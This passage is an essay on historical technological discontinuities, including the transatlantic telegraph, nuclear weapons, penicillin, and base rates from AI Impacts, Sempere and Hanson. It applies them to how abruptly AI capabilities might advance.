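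Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. For example, record superconducting temperatures rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the change and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. Some overlap is also inevitable, because the first record on a much steeper line will be well above the old record.

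### The Atlantic telegraph

Telegraphy was a large business on land long before it crossed the ocean. Samuel Morse sent a telegraph message from Washington to Baltimore in 1844, and within five years companies had laid more than 21,000 miles of line, according to Economic Historian (2024). News still had to cross to Europe by ship. CFR Education (2017) puts the whole journey, by land and sea, at twelve days. The crossing alone took about nine days, and telegraph lines to the ports could shorten only the land part.

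The first transatlantic cable barely worked, and it failed within weeks. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) reports that Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took 16 hours and President Buchanan's 149-word reply took 10 hours. Grace estimates that a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* reports a jump of 2,085 years of progress for a 140-character message. But AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years across all telecommunications between 1840 and 2015 when it measured capacity times distance, the measure used for fibre optics. The transatlantic measure also leaves out technologies that worked only on land, which hides the telegraph's earlier progress.

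Engineers and investors could have produced a lasting cable somewhat sooner. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, writes that the first cable eventually failed because its designers and operators disagreed about how signals travel through very long cables. Cyrus Field, who led all five attempts to lay a cable, then could not raise enough money until 1864. Investors' doubts were reasonable after such a failure, but they left the idea unused for about six years. The next cable snapped in 1865 after more than 1,000 miles had been laid, and Field's team succeeded a year later.

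An earlier transatlantic telegraph cable would have caused almost as large a jump, because ships were improving so slowly that any working cable would have been centuries ahead of them. Delay made the jump in flight larger, because planes kept getting faster during the years when they could not cross the Atlantic. Competition can shrink a jump like the one in flight by bringing the release forward, but it could do little to shrink the telegraph's, because a cable that stopped halfway across the ocean was worthless.

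### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice. In 1945 an early nuclear bomb reached about 4,500 times the power of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress on the earlier trend if that trend was exponential, and more than 3,000 years under its other assumptions.

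Nuclear chain reactions need a critical mass, but AI Impacts says nuclear weapons were such a large jump because of the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Christiano argues that AI will progress gradually, but he considers the argument for a jump much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology. He explains in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that there are only a few kinds of stored energy, and none falls between chemical and nuclear. Engineers also couldn't make a bomb much cheaper by making it weaker or less reliable, so there was no market for poor early versions.

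The energy in uranium had always existed, but nobody could have used it much sooner, because physicists discovered fission only in 1938. By the time they understood that a bomb was possible, Grace suggests, building one was already worth a huge effort. The United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 prices, roughly 90% of it on building factories and producing the nuclear material. The government had to create most of the capacity before it could use the discovery, unlike a laboratory that already has spare chips.

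The jump also disappears when explosives are compared by cost. By 1946 the United States had built nine bombs, each equal to about 20,000 tons of TNT. Spreading the $20 billion development cost over those 180,000 tons gives $111,000 a ton, compared with about $10,500 for TNT, both in 2014 prices. Even without the development cost, a bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. Christiano estimates that by 1950, with more than 100 bombs in stock, nuclear attacks on cities had become about ten times cheaper than firebombing.

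A commenter on Christiano's post objects that cost per ton doesn't capture the atomic bomb's military importance, since one plane could now do what had taken a whole bombing campaign. Others reply that the United States had fewer than 100 bombs as late as 1948 and only slow planes to carry them. The energy of a single bomb jumped in 1945, but a usable arsenal took years to build. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

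### What people were paid to improve

If the market argument is right, jumps should be rarer in measures that people work hard to improve. AI Impacts' categories allow a rough test, since they distinguish features from performance measures. A feature is a desirable quality that is not a technology's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. A performance measure is closer to that purpose, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day.

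| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps of ten years or more, per trend | Trends with a jump of a century or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 4.6 | 11 |
| Technical features | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Everything else | 8 | 0.6 | 1 |

This fits the prediction well. If the 11 product trends with large jumps had been drawn at random from all 22, the chance of including none of the six performance measures would have been about 1 in 160. That figure overstates the evidence because the trends are not independent. For example, several track the height of structures in slightly different ways, so the same tower can count more than once. The table also includes jumps that were not robust. Grace leaves open whether more effort makes a trend smoother.

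The Atlantic crossings don't fit the market argument well. Shipping companies had competed over speed for about eighty years, and a newspaper had offered a large prize for the first non-stop flight. Fast messages were valuable too. People spent plenty of money on crossing the ocean quickly, but most of it went into better ships. Faster ships could not have prevented the jumps, because no ship could approach the speed of a plane or a telegraph signal.

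Penicillin is a better example of how competing advances can leave an overlooked technology with less to add. Korzekwa reports that scepticism and misunderstanding delayed the development of this very valuable drug by ten years. Yet AI Impacts found no sudden drop in American syphilis deaths when it arrived. Doctors already had a drug known as the "magic bullet", and penicillin's main advantage seems to have been that it was much less unpleasant to take.

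### A less selective sample

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors probably had not chosen them because they had advanced abruptly. Relying mainly on the Wikipedia article for each, he judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the sample.

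That is much higher than the "extremely low" rate AI Impacts had assumed in an earlier analysis, but Sempere judged which jumps were "big" without using a fixed number of years as a threshold. He guessed that closer study would confirm a third of the 12 as large and robust, or 4 of the 50 technologies. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had already studied seven of the technologies Sempere rated as plausibly big and had found large, robust jumps in three. At that rate, about 5 of the 50 would qualify, or 10%.

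The same researcher warned that some of Sempere's categories are very broad. Robotics covers hundreds of separate inventions, so it could easily contain one jump even if jumps are rare. The chance of a jump in any particular invention would then be much lower than 10%.

The chance of a jump in any given decade is lower still. Among technologies that did jump, Sempere found an average wait of 88 years, counted from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. This suggests that a technology that will jump at some point has about a 1% chance of doing so each year. A technology with a 10% chance of ever jumping would then have about a 1% chance of jumping in any given decade. For AI, Sempere raised the chance of ever jumping to 30% and the yearly chance to 2%, which gives between 5% and 6% per decade. He admits he had no principled method for this adjustment.

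### Many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson argues from research on innovation in general that most of its value comes from many small improvements, with nuclear weapons among the exceptions (*How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Overcoming Bias, 2018). He repeated the point in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*.

Hanson's evidence includes citation counts for research papers. In every field, a few papers get far more citations than the rest. When each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year, the distribution is nearly the same in most fields. Hanson infers that the importance of advances is about equally uneven in every field. He thinks one big advance, such as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, shouldn't change the expected pattern, just as one big earthquake shouldn't. He would change his mind about AI if citations to recent machine learning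 papers were distributed much more unevenly than those in other fields, or if two very large advances came in a row.

Citations are a weak guide to the size of a jump. Hanson concedes that they might reflect only a paper's rank within its field, in which case every field would look alike even if some progressed much more unevenly than others. The citation curve that fields share also doesn't show how many innovations each field has. If the largest innovation is worth 20 times the average, it supplies 2% of the progress in a field with 1,000 innovations but 20% in a field with 100. Byrnes's brain-like method could likewise supply a large share of its field's progress, since he expects it to need very little further work once somebody finds it.

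In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson calls three things quite rare: very uneven advances, technologies that improve many abilities at once, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A commenter points out that the first two are probably correlated, because an AI that could improve itself might advance both broadly and abruptly. Multiplying the three small probabilities together would therefore probably understate the chance of all three happening at once.

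### From ships and bombs to AI

Estimates of AI's chance of a large robust jump based on AI Impacts' survey differ greatly depending on whether jumps are counted per year or per data point. The survey's trends averaged 0.001 large robust jumps a year, which would mean a 0.1% chance for AI in any one year. But 1.4% of new data points were large robust jumps, and record-setting reasoning models have appeared about seven times a year, so the yearly chance would be about 9%. Neither figure is a sensible forecast, since both come from trends chosen for their jumps. The survey also did not count jumps worth a year or two of progress, which are the most likely to matter in AI.

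A fast trend also makes it harder for one large project to get far ahead. A commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret trillion-dollar government project at a time when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. It would have cost 10,000 times as much, but AI computing was then growing fast enough to make up that difference in less than four years. Even at the 3.5-fold yearly growth that Redwood Research estimates, it would take a little over seven years, still too few for AI Impacts to count the project as a jump.

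AI could spread much faster than nuclear weapons. A commenter on Christiano's post observes that the United States took years to mass-produce nuclear weapons after inventing them, whereas a developer can copy software almost immediately. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* answers that all software is this easy to copy, and that this rarely causes a jump because each new copy usually replaces a slightly worse program. Easy copying can still increase the effect of a jump that has another cause.

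Thresholds like the width of the Atlantic are harder to rule out. But customers can often use a partly capable AI system with human help, so AI has more useful intermediate stages than an ocean crossing had.

A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* suggests that AI may also resemble large ships and buildings, because developers mostly make bigger versions of what already exists. Another commenter finds this plausible, because the height of buildings was a poor guide to what builders could do. After the Great Pyramid, nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. But the second commenter doubts that AI will follow the same pattern, since most of the relevant abilities are far more valuable than height.

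Korzekwa expects the first version of an important AI capability to perform poorly and then improve quickly, as planes and lasers did. He makes an exception for a project like the one that built the atomic bomb, where the government needed a working weapon at once, in secret and from very scarce materials. The engineers therefore solved many practical problems before they tested anything. A state that spent billions on AI under similar pressure might produce a first version that was already powerful. Korzekwa gives about a 50% chance that at least one of the patterns he describes is mostly wrong.
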